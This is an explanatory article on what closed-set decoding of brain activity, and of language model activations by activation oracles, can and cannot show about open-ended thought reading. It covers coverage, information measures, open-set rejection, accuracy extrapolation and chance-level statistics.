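# What closed-set decoding of neural activity shows about open-ended reading of thoughts

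## What it means to decode a thought from a list

Neural decoding is the attempt to infer what a person is seeing, hearing or thinking about from a recording of their brain activity. Researchers now apply the same idea to language models by copying out numbers from inside the model and trying to infer what they represent. A decoder is the procedure that turns such a recording into a statement about content. In closed-set decoding, the answer must come from a list the experimenters fixed before the test. In open-ended decoding, there is no list, and the true content could be anything in the domain, such as any scene a person might picture or any sentence they might be about to speak.

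Much of the evidence on "mind reading" is closed-set, although the popular phrase suggests the open-ended kind. *Encoding and decoding in fMRI* (Naselaris, Kay and colleagues, 2011) described sorting brain activity into categories as the most popular way of analysing the information in it. A result from this method can be sound and still leave open whether the decoder could name anything its designers had not listed.

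### Recordings, training and testing

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood flow, which changes where neurons have been active. Gallant Lab's *Brain Decoding*, an FAQ from a neuroscience laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, says this indirect measure loses much of the information in the neurons' own activity. The scanner returns one number per voxel, a block of tissue a few millimetres across, and the response typically peaks six to eight seconds after the neurons fire, according to the review *Linguistics and human brain*. Electroencephalography (EEG) detects electric fields at the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) magnetic fields just outside the head. Both track activity by the millisecond but locate it less precisely than fMRI does, EEG only to within centimetres. Surgeons can also implant electrodes on the brain's surface or in its tissue,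 where the finest ones detect single neurons firing. The clinical review *Brain-computer interface* puts the signal-to-noise ratio of invasive sensors at about a hundred times that of scalp EEG. But only patients have these implants, and they cover a small part of the brain.

Researchers don't need a scanner to record a language model's internal activity. The model computes its output by passing lists of numbers, called activations, through a stack of layers, and researchers can copy any of these lists exactly. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers took an activation from a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through a model and passed it to a second model along with a question about it. Whether the source is a brain or a model, the decoder receives a row of numbers. To train a decoder, researchers collect recordings whose content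 they already know, such as scans of people looking at labelled pictures, and adjust the decoder's weights until its outputs match the labels. The simplest common design, a linear classifier, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. Researchers then test the decoder on recordings they kept out of training, because a decoder with thousands of weights can fit chance patterns in the training data. These test recordings usually belong to the same categories as the training recordings.

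### Classification, identification and reconstruction

Gallant Lab divides brain decoding into three tasks. One is classification, in which the decoder determines which of several possible states a person is in. In an early example from 2003, Cox and Savoy showed people pictures of birds, chairs, garden gnomes, horses, teapots and other objects, and trained classifiers to identify from the fMRI pattern which category a person was seeing.

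Identification means picking out the specific item that a person saw, heard or imagined from a known list. *Identifying natural images from human brain activity* (Kay, Naselaris and colleagues, 2008) compared the task to a magician's trick of naming the card you drew. Two of the paper's authors looked at 1,750 photographs while fMRI recorded their brain activity. The team used these data to fit a model of each voxel that described where in the visual field it responds, and to what orientation and fineness of detail. Each person then looked at 120 photographs that had not been used in the fitting. The models predicted a pattern of activity for each of the 120, and the decoder chose the photograph whose predicted pattern correlated best with the measured one. It chose correctly for 92% of the pictures in one person and 72% in the other, compared with 0.8% expected from guessing.

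In reconstruction, the decoder produces the content itself, even when that content is entirely new. The laboratory's own example is a hypothetical device that plays back a dream. Miyawaki, Uchida and colleagues (2008) did something more modest with real data in *Visual Image Reconstruction from Human Brain Activity*. They showed two people 440 random patterns on a ten-by-ten grid of squares, each either flickering or blank. They trained many small decoders, each estimating the contrast in one patch of the grid, and combined their outputs into a picture. The combined decoder could draw letters and geometric shapes that were not among the training patterns. The grid allows 2^100 images, or about 10^30, so nobody could have measured brain activity for each one beforehand.

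The decoder can produce any pattern, but only on the grid. If someone had looked at a photograph of a train, the best possible output would have been a sketch made of a hundred squares, and a person looking at the sketch would have had to supply the word "train".

### What a study fixes in advance

Before a test, experimenters separately decide which labels to use in training, which candidates the decoder may choose among, and how to score an answer. In ordinary classification, the training labels and the candidates are the same list, so the two are easy to confuse. But Kay and colleagues used 120 candidate photographs that had not been training examples, and they could swap in a different set without refitting the model.

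The scoring rule can reintroduce a list even when the decoder worked without one. Miyawaki and colleagues scored their drawings partly by correlation with the true pattern, which averaged 0.68 for one person and 0.62 for the other. They also tested whether each drawing was closer to the true pattern than to any of a set of random ones, and performance stayed far above chance with sets of up to ten million. This test shows that a drawing resembles the true pattern more than random patterns do, but it doesn't show whether a viewer could recognise the image from the drawing.

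Two closed-set scores may not be comparable. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (2026), which describes a contest in decoding words from brain recordings, names the choice of vocabulary as a key reason results in the field are hard to compare. The contest's organisers track performance on two lists of fifty words.

When a language model does the decoding, the wording of the question can supply the list. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports on an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. When asked "What answer is this model going to give?", the oracle was right 2 times in 16. When asked about the same activations whether the model would say "walk" or "drive", it was right 11 times in 16. The second question names the possible answers, which also makes a guess more likely to be right. Random guessing between the two words would be right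 eight times on average, and 11 or more times about 10% of the time, so the score of 11 is weak evidence that the oracle read anything from the activations.

A larger candidate set gives stronger evidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model* (2026) describes tests in which the target was a secret word, one of twenty. When the oracles answered in free text, their wrong answers almost never included any of the twenty words; they were "password", "yes", or blank. The researchers then tried a forced choice on these same failures, scoring only the twenty candidates so that the decoder had to return one of them. It picked the right word in a third to a half of cases, compared with 5% for guessing. The activations evidently held information about the word, but these oracles needed the list to recover it.

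### Four steps from a list to a thought

Suppose researchers train a classifier on brain scans of people looking at dogs, houses, faces and chairs, and it correctly labels nine in ten new scans from those four categories. If someone in the scanner then thinks of a train, the classifier still computes its four scores and returns the label with the highest score, because it can't output anything else.

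A decoder may appear confident in a label even when the person was thinking of something not on its list. A common design turns each score *s* into a probability by dividing *e* to the power *s* by the sum of the same quantity over all labels. If the scores are 1 for dog, 3 for house, 0 for face and 2 for chair, "house" comes out at 64%. If every score were ten lower, as might happen with a recording that fits nothing on the list, "house" would still come out at 64%. The percentage measures how far "house" beats the other three labels, not whether the person had any of the four in mind.

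A person may be thinking of something that isn't on the decoder's list, and this is the first problem to address before a closed-set result can support an open-ended claim. *Image identification from brain activity using the population receptive field model* (Zuiderbaan, Harvey and Dumoulin, 2017) gives a close parallel: a classifier trained to separate houses from faces cannot distinguish the activity evoked by animals from that evoked by trees. How much this matters in practice depends on coverage, the probability that what a person has in mind is on the list. *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) points out that accuracy within a vocabulary leaves this out. Designers can add a rejection option, "none of these", which would stop the decoder from answering "house" when someone is thinking of a train but would not let it answer "train".

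The second step is to decode a new kind of content, or a new combination of familiar things. Adding "train" to the list at test time doesn't help a classifier that has no weights for trains. Kay and colleagues note that conventional classifiers can identify an image only if researchers have already measured the activity it evokes. A decoder that describes content by its features is more likely to succeed, because a train shares edges, wheels and a metallic surface with other things that may have been in the training set, but whether it does succeed has to be tested. A strict test makes trains a held-out category, used only for testing and never for training. Testing on new photographs of familiar kinds of object is less strict. New combinations add another difficulty. If someone pictures a dog chasing a train, a decoder that returns "dog" and "train" has both nouns right but hasn't established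 which is chasing which.

Decoding what a person thinks of freely is a further step from decoding what an experimenter shows or requests, and the evidence for it is encouraging but limited. Naselaris and colleagues describe one experiment in which a classifier trained on seen Xs and Os also worked on imagined ones, and another that did the same with everyday objects. Seeing and imagining therefore evoke similar patterns in higher visual areas. But the imagined items still came from the classifiers' own categories, and the researchers knew when the imagining took place. When a person thinks of a train unprompted, researchers don't know when the thought occurs and can check the decoder's answer only by asking the person.

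A thought also comes without repeats, and averaging over repeats makes decoding much more accurate. The 92% and 72% accuracies in the photograph experiment came from activity averaged over 13 viewings of each picture. From single viewings, Kay and colleagues got 51% and 32%. Those figures are still far above chance, but the viewers were looking at the pictures on a screen. For dreams and imagination, Gallant Lab expects accuracy to depend on how closely those processes resemble normal perception.

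Finally, the answer may be right and owe little to the recording. Suppose the decoder has a full vocabulary and returns "train", correctly. Many such decoders combine two sources of information by Bayes' theorem:

P(content | recording) ∝ P(recording | content) × P(content)

The left side is the probability of some content given the recording. The first factor on the right measures how well the recording fits that content. The last factor is the prior, the probability the decoder assigns to that content before it receives any recording. Naselaris and colleagues call it "completely independent of brain activity". Suppose the recording fits "tram" twice as well as "train", but the prior makes "train" ten times as probable as "tram". The decoder then rates "train" five times as probable as "tram". If the person was thinking of a train, the experimenters count the answer as correct, even though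 the recording fits "tram" better.

Using a prior is legitimate, and a good one will often correct a poor recording. *Bayesian reconstruction of natural images from human brain activity* (Naselaris, Prenger and colleagues, 2009), for example, used a prior drawn from natural images to reconstruct complex photographs from noisy fMRI signals. But a fluent sentence or a sharp picture may come largely from what a language or image model has learned is common, rather than from the recording. Researchers can check this by running the same pipeline on noise, or on no input, and measuring how much of the score remains.

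How relevant a study is to open-ended decoding depends on which of these steps it tests. The four-label classifier was right nine times in ten, but that result tests none of them. The photograph experiment tested new images, but the true image was always among the candidates and always on the screen. The grid experiment went further because its decoder produced pictures without a candidate set or any prior about images, but its participants were also looking at what the decoder had to draw.

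## What a score on a fixed list implies when the list is opened

Suppose a decoder correctly identifies 90% of words from a list of 50. To predict how it would do on someone's unrestricted thoughts, a researcher would also need to know how often those thoughts fall within the 50 words, what the decoder returns when they don't, and how much its accuracy drops as the list grows.

### How forced choice divides up the probability

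A formula shows why the four-label classifier could put "house" at 64% even for a recording that fitted nothing on its list. Write q_i for the probability that a decoder gives to item i when it may answer with anything at all. With k items on the list, forced choice reports

P(item i | the answer is on the list) = q_i / (q_1 + q_2 + … + q_k)

Suppose a decoder with a full vocabulary gives "house" a probability of 0.06%, "chair" 0.02%, and "dog" and "face" 0.01% each. These add up to 0.1%, so the decoder has put 99.9% of its probability on other words. If the choice is restricted to these four words, the probability of "house" becomes 0.06 divided by 0.1, or 60%. A classifier trained on just those four labels outputs only their relative probabilities, so nobody can recover the 0.1% from its output.

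Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, used this formula in the secret-word tests described earlier, and the resulting percentages predicted accuracy well. For all four oracles, the more confident half of the answers was at least 90% correct. But the secret word was always one of the twenty on the list. If it had not been, the formula would still have divided 100% among the twenty wrong words.

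Torrielli and colleagues consider the case with no list the most important for auditing, because an auditor looking for a hidden objective doesn't know in advance what it is. They recommend ranking the oracle's free-text answers there, either by their probability or by how often the oracle repeats them when sampled again. With both methods, a right answer outranked a wrong one at least 66% of the time on every oracle, compared with 50% for random ranking. With forced choice, the figure was 92% to 96%.

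A small total probability for the listed words doesn't prove that the true content is off the list. An open decoder divides its probability among many strings, including generic ones such as "secret", which leaves less for the specific word. Researchers call this surface form competition. Forced choice removes this competition, which is one reason it can recover a word that free text misses. A total of 0.1% may mean that the true content is off the list, or only that the decoder had many other strings to choose from.

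### Coverage and bits per choice

A decoder that must answer from a list can't be right about anything off it. Its accuracy on unrestricted content is therefore a product:

open accuracy = coverage × accuracy on the list

If the items on a list make up 5% of what comes up in open use, a decoder with a perfect score on the list would be right 5% of the time. The accuracy multiplied by coverage in this estimate has to be weighted by how often each item comes up, but many tests report balanced accuracy, which counts every item equally. On a 50-word list where one word accounts for 80% of use, a decoder that gets that word right half the time and the other 49 every time has a balanced accuracy of 99% and a weighted accuracy of 60%.

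Accuracy also takes no account of how many options the decoder had to choose among. Researchers who build brain-computer interfaces often convert it into bits, using a formula that Wolpaw and colleagues popularised in 1998. One bit is the information that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. For a list of V items and a decoder that is right with probability P, the information per choice is

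I = log₂ V + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P) / (V − 1)]

The formula assumes that the user is equally likely to mean any of the V items and that errors fall evenly on the wrong ones. The decoder then also returns each item equally often, so an observer who hasn't seen the output faces log₂ V bits of uncertainty about it. The other two terms subtract the uncertainty about the output that errors would leave even if the observer knew what the user meant. A decoder that guesses at random conveys zero bits. One that chooses between two items with 90% accuracy conveys 0.53 bits, and a perfect decoder for 50 items conveys 5.64.

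In *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (September 2026), Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones extend the calculation from words on a decoder's list to words off it. They use a reference distribution p, which gives the probability that a user wants to say each word in the language. The coverage C of the decoder's list S is the sum of p over the words in S. Let X be the intended word and Y the output. They assume that when X is off the list, the user doesn't attempt it and the decoder outputs nothing.

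Under that assumption, the output reveals first whether the word was on the list, because silence always means that it wasn't. The information in this yes-or-no fact is the binary entropy of C:

H₂(C) = −C log₂ C − (1 − C) log₂ (1 − C)

The output then reveals something about which word it was, but only in the fraction C of cases where there is an output. The two amounts add:

I(X;Y) = H₂(C) + C × I(X;Y | X is on the list)

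Jayalath and colleagues drop the first term, since it doesn't help identify a word, and call the second term open-vocabulary mutual information (OVMI). When coverage is complete, words are equally likely, and errors are spread evenly across the wrong words, OVMI reduces to Wolpaw's formula.

In the worked example, a user may mean any of 1,000 equally likely words. System A supports 50 of them and always identifies those correctly. System B supports all 1,000 and is right half the time. For A, coverage is 0.05 and the information within the list is log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits, so OVMI is 0.05 × 5.64 = 0.28 bits. For B, coverage is 1 and Wolpaw's formula gives 9.97 − 0.50 − 5.48 = 3.98 bits. A perfect system would convey 9.97 bits. B therefore conveys about fourteen times as much information as A, even though its accuracy is half as high.

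Words aren't equally likely, which affects the calculation in two ways. A list of common words covers more of what people say than its length suggests, but each word carries less information because it was easier to guess beforehand. The paper re-scores published speech systems using its default reference distribution, which comes from word counts in film and television subtitles. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* reports the measure, calculated with the same word counts, alongside accuracy. It's hard to see what could provide similar counts for thoughts, so any figure for how much of them a list covers is likely to be a guess.

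Jayalath and colleagues observed the trade-off between common words and easily decoded ones in a test on MEG recordings of one person listening to speech. They trained a decoder once, with 250 candidate words, then restricted it to shorter lists chosen in different ways, counting every word off the list as an error. Lists chosen to maximise OVMI scored up to 16.3% higher, in relative terms, than lists of the most frequent words, though the advantage shrank as the lists grew. The best short list therefore depended on which words the decoder could tell apart as well as on how often people say them.

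### When the person doesn't stay silent

It is reasonable to assume that users of a speech device will abstain, because someone who knows that the device supports 50 words can keep quiet or rephrase when none of them fits. OVMI doesn't count rephrasing, so it may understate what a cooperative user could communicate. Someone whose thoughts a decoder reads covertly has no reason to keep quiet or rephrase, and will think of things that aren't on the list without signaling it.

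If System A responds to each of the 950 unsupported words by returning one of its 50 at random, then over 1,000 thoughts, one for each word, each listed word will come up about twenty times and be right once. The information between thought and output is still 0.28 bits, because random answers add none. But an observer could trust every output when the user kept silent on unsupported words, and now only about one output in twenty is correct. OVMI is the same in both situations, so it can't measure how far to believe a covert reading.

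The answers to unlisted thoughts might not be random. If "tram" always came out as "train", the word would be wrong, but it would still carry some information about the thought, which someone who knew the pattern could use.

The silent user supplied the first term of the equation, which the definition of OVMI leaves out. At 5% coverage this term is 0.29 bits, slightly more than the 0.28 bits that System A conveys about the words themselves. In covert reading, the decoder would have to extract that information from the recording by recognising when a thought isn't on its list.

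### Rejection and base rates

Suppose a decoder has a rejection option that works fairly well. When a thought is on the list, the decoder accepts it 90% of the time. When a thought is off the list, it wrongly accepts it 10% of the time. If 5% of thoughts are on the list, then out of 1,000 thoughts 50 are listed and the decoder accepts 45 of them. It also accepts 95 of the 950 that aren't. Only 45 of its 140 "on the list" verdicts are right, or 32%. In general, with detection rate d and false-alarm rate f,

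P(on the list | accepted) = C·d / [C·d + (1 − C)·f]

After accepting a thought as one on the list, the decoder must choose a label for it. If it correctly labels 90% of the accepted thoughts that are on the list, about 29% of all the labels it returns are right. An answer of "none of these" is right over 99% of the time, but most thoughts were off the list to begin with.

If the list covered half of all thoughts, 90% of the same detector's acceptances would be correct. To reach 90% when the list covers only 5% of thoughts, the detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 0.5% without missing more listed thoughts. An ordinary closed-set test can't measure that rate, because every recording in the test belongs to a listed category.

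Computer vision researchers ran into the same problem with photographs. In 2013 Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, used the term "open set" for tests in which new classes turn up, and argued that a classifier facing them has to be able to reject an input as unknown. Their measure of how open a problem is depends on three counts of classes:

openness = 1 − √[2 × training / (testing + target)]

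Here "target" is the number of classes the system has to identify. When the three counts are equal, openness is zero. A system trained to identify 50 words and tested on 1,000 has an openness of 69%, and the figure approaches 100% as the number of test classes grows. Openness depends on the number of classes and not on how often each occurs, so it can't replace coverage. In a language of 1,000 words, a list of fifty everyday words gives the same openness as a list of fifty obscure ones.

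Scheirer and colleagues also explained why standard classifiers accept things they shouldn't. A linear support vector machine, a common type of classifier, separates dogs from frogs and birds by placing a flat boundary between the training examples. It labels everything on the dogs' side "dog", however far from any dog it has seen, so it may label a raccoon "dog" too. They defined open space risk as the share of the region labelled "dog" that lies far from the training examples, and trained classifiers to keep both this risk and the ordinary error on training data low. Their version adds a second boundary, so that only the space between the two counts as "dog".

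Two simpler remedies are to reject any answer with low confidence and to train an extra "other" category. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of the field, argues that neither is enough, because unknown inputs don't necessarily produce low confidence. The forced-choice formula, for example, can produce a confident winner from four tiny probabilities. An "other" category helps with the kinds of thing researchers put in it, but thoughts off the list are much more varied than thoughts on it. A few hundred scans of people looking at landscapes may do little to prepare a decoder for a tune or a worry about rent.

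### What happens as the list grows

Rejection leaves the list as short as it was. The other way to deal with missing content is to add it to the list, and then the decoder has more wrong answers to choose from. A simple model gives a sense of the cost. Suppose the decoder scores every candidate, that the wrong items' scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the right item's score comes from the same distribution shifted up by c. The decoder is right when the right item's score beats all the others. With k items on the list,

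accuracy(k) = ∫ φ(z − c) Φ(z)^(k−1) dz

where the integral runs over all values of z. The first factor is the probability density of the right item scoring z. Φ(z) is the probability that one wrong item scores below z, and raising it to the power k − 1 gives the probability that they all do.

For two items the integral simplifies to Φ(c/√2), so an accuracy of 90% means that c is 1.81. The same c determines the accuracy for every other length of list. The last two columns below assume, as in the example of Systems A and B, that the person may be thinking of any of 1,000 equally likely things.

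| Items on the list | Accuracy on the list | Compared with guessing | Coverage | Open accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 times | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 61% | 6 times | 1% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 35% | 17 times | 5% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 26% | 26 times | 10% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 times | 100% | 8.8% |

The signal is equally strong in every row. Accuracy on the list falls from 90% to about 9%, while open accuracy rises from 0.2% to the same 9%. Open accuracy rises because, in this example, coverage grows faster than accuracy on the list falls. A researcher who wanted to know what a person was thinking would therefore choose the bottom row, even though the top row has the more impressive score.

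Small differences between high scores on a short list can also mean large differences on a longer one. A decoder that was right half the time among 1,000 items would score about 99% when choosing between two. That score is only modestly higher than the 90% decoder's, but on the longer list the better decoder is right more than five times as often.

Comparing a score with chance does not remove the effect of list length either. Zheng and Benjamini (2016), in *Estimating Mutual Information from Average Classification Error*, discuss a measure of decoding strength from a meta-analysis of brain studies, which subtracts chance from accuracy and divides the result by chance. They note that nobody had supplied a theory to justify it. For the signal in the table, the measure would be 0.8 with two items and 87 with 1,000.

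Zheng and Benjamini derived the integral above for a wide class of problems, with c equal to the square root of twice the mutual information between stimulus and response, in natural units. By this formula, a 90% score between two items implies about 2.4 bits of information in the recording, although a choice between two items can convey at most one bit. Closed-set tests can therefore understate a signal as well as overstate it. The result requires high-dimensional data whose components are roughly independent and each weakly informative. It also applies to the best possible classifier, and a real one may score lower.

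### When the extrapolation fails

Without the normal curves, a score between two items determines very little about a longer list. Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2016), in *How many faces can be recognized?*, proved a more general rule. For a given recording, let U be the probability that the right item outscores one wrong item drawn at random. If the wrong items are independent draws, the right one beats k − 1 of them with probability U^(k−1). The expected accuracy on a list of k items is the average of this quantity over recordings:

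accuracy(k) = E[U^(k−1)]

Accuracy between two items is then the average of U, and many different distributions of U have the same average. If U is 0.9 for every recording, accuracy among 1,000 items is 0.9^999, which is effectively zero. If instead 80% of recordings are so clear that the right item always wins, and the other 20% are pure noise with U at 0.5, the average is still 0.9 but accuracy among 1,000 items is 80%. The normal model's 9% lies between these two results, and a researcher can't tell from a two-item score alone which case applies.

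Using a longer list in the original test narrows the possibilities, but accuracy on a very long list depends on how close U is to 1, which tests with short lists measure poorly. With 20 items, a decoder scores 98.1% if its U is always 0.999 and 99.8% if its U is always 0.9999. With 400 items, the scores are 67% and 96%.

Zheng and colleagues tested such predictions on printed Telugu characters. They trained five kinds of classifier on 20 characters and tried to predict how well the classifiers would do on 400. The last column shows their predictions from the normal-curve integral.

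| Classifier | 20 characters | 400 characters | Predicted for 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 94.7% | 60.1% | 76.9% |
| Logistic regression | 92.2% | 71.1% | 68.6% |
| Support vector machine | 86.0% | 54.5% | 54.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 96.4% | 59.1% | 83.9% |
| Deep neural network | 99.5% | 98.6% | 95.7% |

The prediction was almost exact for the support vector machine and 25 points too high for nearest neighbours. Nearest neighbours beat logistic regression by four points on the short list but lost to it by twelve on the long one, so even the weaker claim that one decoder is better than another may not hold for a longer list. For the neural network, assuming that accuracy would stay at 99.5% worked better than any of the paper's three methods. The theory assumes that the decoder scores each class separately, using only that class's training data, but a network that learns its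 own features can improve as it trains on more classes. The paper describes its results as "too inconclusive" to recommend any of the methods in practice.

A year later, the same team's *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems* (Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini, 2017) introduced a method that estimates the distribution of U from the accuracies on all the shorter lists that a dataset contains. The error depended most on how many times longer the new list was than the old one. In simulations starting from 5,000 classes, the typical error was under one percentage point when the list doubled and about five points when it became twenty times longer, even at the signal strength where the method did worst. Starting from 500 classes, a twentyfold extension gave errors of about ten points. Brain studies with four or fifty categories are a much weaker starting point. *Predicting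 Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes* (2020) addresses the same problem using a curve built by comparing, for a fixed data point, the score of its true class with the scores of the others.

In a well-known extrapolation from their photograph experiment, Kay and colleagues estimated that the candidate set would have to reach about 10^9.5 images, or three billion, before accuracy fell below 10%. For each recording, they smoothed the observed scores of the wrong images into a continuous curve, used it to estimate the probability of beating one random image, and raised that probability to the power of the number of rivals. Zheng and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that the result depends heavily on the amount of smoothing. With too little, a recording that beat every rival in the original set is given a probability of 1, so it stays correct however long the list becomes.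 Zheng and colleagues tested two versions of the method on the neural network in the Telugu test, differing only in how the software chose the amount of smoothing. From 20 characters, one version predicted 49% accuracy on 400 and the other 39%, when the true figure was 98.6%. On a face-recognition task, though, the same approach did better than Zheng and colleagues' own method, with a typical error of 5 points against 11 when extending from 100 people to 1,672. The estimate of three billion may be close, but it depends on the extreme tail of a distribution that Kay and colleagues could observe only with vastly smaller sets.

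All of these calculations assume that the items on the short list are a random sample of the longer one. Zheng and colleagues showed in 2016 that no useful bound exists without some assumption of this kind, because the original items could be easy to tell apart and the new ones nearly identical, or the reverse. Experimenters seldom choose categories at random. Faces, houses, chairs and dogs are popular because they differ so much from one another, whereas a list of everything a person might think of would include thousands of close neighbours, such as trams and trains. Accuracy would then probably fall faster than any of these formulas predict, although more of the errors would be near misses.

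## Chance levels and the baselines a decoder has to beat

When a decoder scores above chance, researchers usually conclude that the recording contains information about the labels. That conclusion requires enough trials to rule out luck and a comparison that rules out other ways of getting the answers right. Even then, the decoder may extract very little information. A decoder that gets 51% of 10,000 two-way choices right is significantly above chance (p is about 0.02), but by Wolpaw's formula it conveys only about 0.0003 bits per choice.

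### How many correct answers rule out luck

If the classes are equally common, the chance level is one divided by the number of classes. A decoder that guesses will average this score, but its score on any one test can be higher or lower. On a two-class test with 40 trials, it will score above 50% about 44% of the time.

To find out how high a score has to be, researchers calculate how often guessing would do as well. With *n* independent trials and *c* equally likely classes,

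P(at least z correct) = Σ (n choose i) × (1/c)^i × (1 − 1/c)^(n−i)

where the sum runs from i = z to i = n. For 40 trials and two classes, guessing produces 25 or more correct answers 7.7% of the time and 26 or more 4.0% of the time. A decoder therefore needs 26 correct, or 65%, for a one-sided p-value below 0.05.

Combrisson and Jerbi (2015) showed in *Exceeding chance level by chance* that the theoretical chance level can be badly misleading. They generated 100 sets of random numbers, randomly divided each set into classes, and ran several common classifiers on them. Although there was nothing to decode, two-class accuracies reached 70% or higher with small samples. The scores below, derived from their formula, are the lowest that give p below 0.05.

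| Trials | Two classes (chance 50%) | Four classes (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 correct (75%) | 9 correct (45%) |
| 40 | 26 correct (65%) | 16 correct (40%) |
| 100 | 59 correct (59%) | 33 correct (33%) |
| 500 | 269 correct (53.8%) | 142 correct (28.4%) |

Combrisson and Jerbi's look-up table lists a threshold of 62.5%, or 25 correct, for 40 trials and two classes. A score has to exceed the threshold to be significant, but it's easy to treat matching it as enough. *See, Hear, or Feel*, which tested a four-choice communication device based on near-infrared light, counted 24 correct out of 72 as significant, although guessing would score at least that high about 7% of the time.

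These thresholds are also valid only for a single test. Someone who tests 20 brain regions at the 5% level should expect one to pass by chance. *HD-EEG Based Classification of Motor-Imagery Related Activity* corrected for 14 tests by dividing the 5% level by 14, which raised the requirement from 167 to 175 correct out of 300.

### Shuffled labels and unequal classes

The binomial formula assumes that trials are independent, but cross-validation, the usual way of testing a decoder, violates this assumption. Researchers divide the data into, for example, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. Each trial therefore helps train the classifiers that label trials in the other parts, so the results are not independent. *MVPA 7*, a set of teaching slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health, recommends the binomial formula only without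 cross-validation, and a permutation test with it.

In a permutation test, researchers shuffle the labels among the trials, rerun the whole procedure, including the training, and record the accuracy. They repeat this many times to find out what the procedure scores when the labels have no connection to the recordings. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (1 + number of shuffles)

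If a decoder is more accurate with the real labels than with any of 99 shuffled sets, p is 0.01. *Electroencephalogram-based decoding cognitive states using convolutional neural network* had five classes, so its theoretical chance level was 20%. A thousand shuffles put the threshold at 25%, and accuracy with the real labels was 40%. With larger samples, shuffling and the formula tend to agree. *Machine learning and EEG can classify passive viewing of discrete categories* gives 100 trials as the minimum for using the formula.

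Unequal class frequencies raise the baseline further. If 80% of the pictures in a test show houses and 20% show faces, a decoder that always answers "house" is right 80% of the time, so the baseline is 80%, the share of the most frequent class. Alternatively, researchers can report balanced accuracy, as *Evidence of emotion-antecedent appraisal checks in electroencephalography and facial electromyography* did. The decoder that always answers "house" gets only 50% on that measure. A permutation test accounts for unequal frequencies automatically, because shuffling the labels doesn't change the class frequencies, so the same decoder also scores 80% on shuffled labels.

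### From a group average to most people

Many studies train a separate classifier for each participant, average the accuracies, and use a t-test to check whether the average is above chance. Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015), in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*, argued that a significant result means only that the decoder works for some people, not that it works for people in general.

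A person's measured accuracy can fall below chance through bad luck, but their true accuracy, the average over unlimited test data, can't. Suppose a brain region responds more strongly to faces in one person and to houses in another. A classifier trained on each person separately can use either difference, so both people have a true accuracy above 50%. Someone whose region responds equally to both has a true accuracy of exactly 50%. Since nobody's true accuracy is below 50%, the average true accuracy across people equals 50% only if the decoder works for no one. Rejecting that possibility shows that the decoder works for at least some people.

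If the true accuracy is 70% for one person in five and 50% for everyone else, the average is 54%. With enough participants, a t-test will reliably show that this average is above chance, even though the decoder fails for 80% of people. In simulations, Allefeld and colleagues found that this test became more likely to give a significant result as the brain differences became less consistent from person to person, whereas an ordinary t-test on average activity becomes less likely to.

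They recommend estimating prevalence, the proportion of people in whom the effect exists. One method uses the lowest accuracy among N participants. Let p be the probability that one person with no effect would score at least that high by luck, and let γ be the prevalence. The probability that all N participants score at least that high is then at most

[(1 − γ) × p + γ]^N

because each person either lacks the effect and gets there by luck, or has it and gets there with a probability of no more than 1. Suppose the lowest of ten participants has a p of 0.2, which would be unconvincing alone. If only half the population had the effect, all ten would score this high at most 0.6^10, or 0.6%, of the time. The researchers can therefore conclude that the effect exists in more than half of people, and by the same calculation in more than about two thirds.

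Studies still test group accuracy against chance. *Decoding event-related potentials* (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish EEG recorded before a person took a dietary supplement, 30 minutes after, and 90 minutes after, and compared the group's average accuracy with the chance level of one third. The three classes were also successive recording periods, so anything that changed over those 90 minutes could have helped the classifiers. The study included a placebo group, without which no significance test could have separated the effect of the supplement from the effect of time.

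### Blocks of pictures and a drifting signal

The timing of the trials caused a much larger problem in a well-known EEG experiment. In 2017 Spampinato and colleagues reported that they could tell which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at with 82.9% accuracy, when guessing gives 2.5%. Six people saw 50 photographs of each kind, each for half a second. All 50 photographs of a kind appeared in one continuous block, followed by ten seconds of blank screen. The researchers then split the trials so that every test trial came from a block that had also supplied training trials.

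EEG signals drift slowly as the skin, the electrodes and the person's alertness change, so recordings made close together resemble one another whatever the person is looking at. A classifier could therefore identify a trial's block and give that block's label without using any response to the picture.

Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, found several signs that this had happened. The original code reached about 93% accuracy on the released data, and almost as much with a single millisecond of recording from a random moment in each trial. The brain's response to a picture unfolds over hundreds of milliseconds, so a classifier that relied on that response should have done worse with so little data. They then repeated the experiment with one new participant, once with the pictures in blocks and once with the same 2,000 pictures in random order. They analysed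 the recordings raw and after filtering out slow changes in the signal.

| Classifier | Blocks, raw | Interleaved, raw | Blocks, filtered | Interleaved, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (the original type) | 63.1% | 0.7% | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 100% | 1.4% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 2.7% | 4.5% | 3.4% |
| Simple neural network | 21.9% | 1.5% | 4.9% | 2.7% |
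| Convolutional network | 85.9% | 2.1% | 60.5% | 2.1% |

Two of the classifiers went from perfect scores to roughly chance when the pictures were interleaved. This could also mean that the brain responds more weakly to interleaved pictures, so Li and colleagues gave all the trials in each interleaved block the same arbitrary label, regardless of what the pictures showed. Accuracy on the raw recordings became nearly perfect again.

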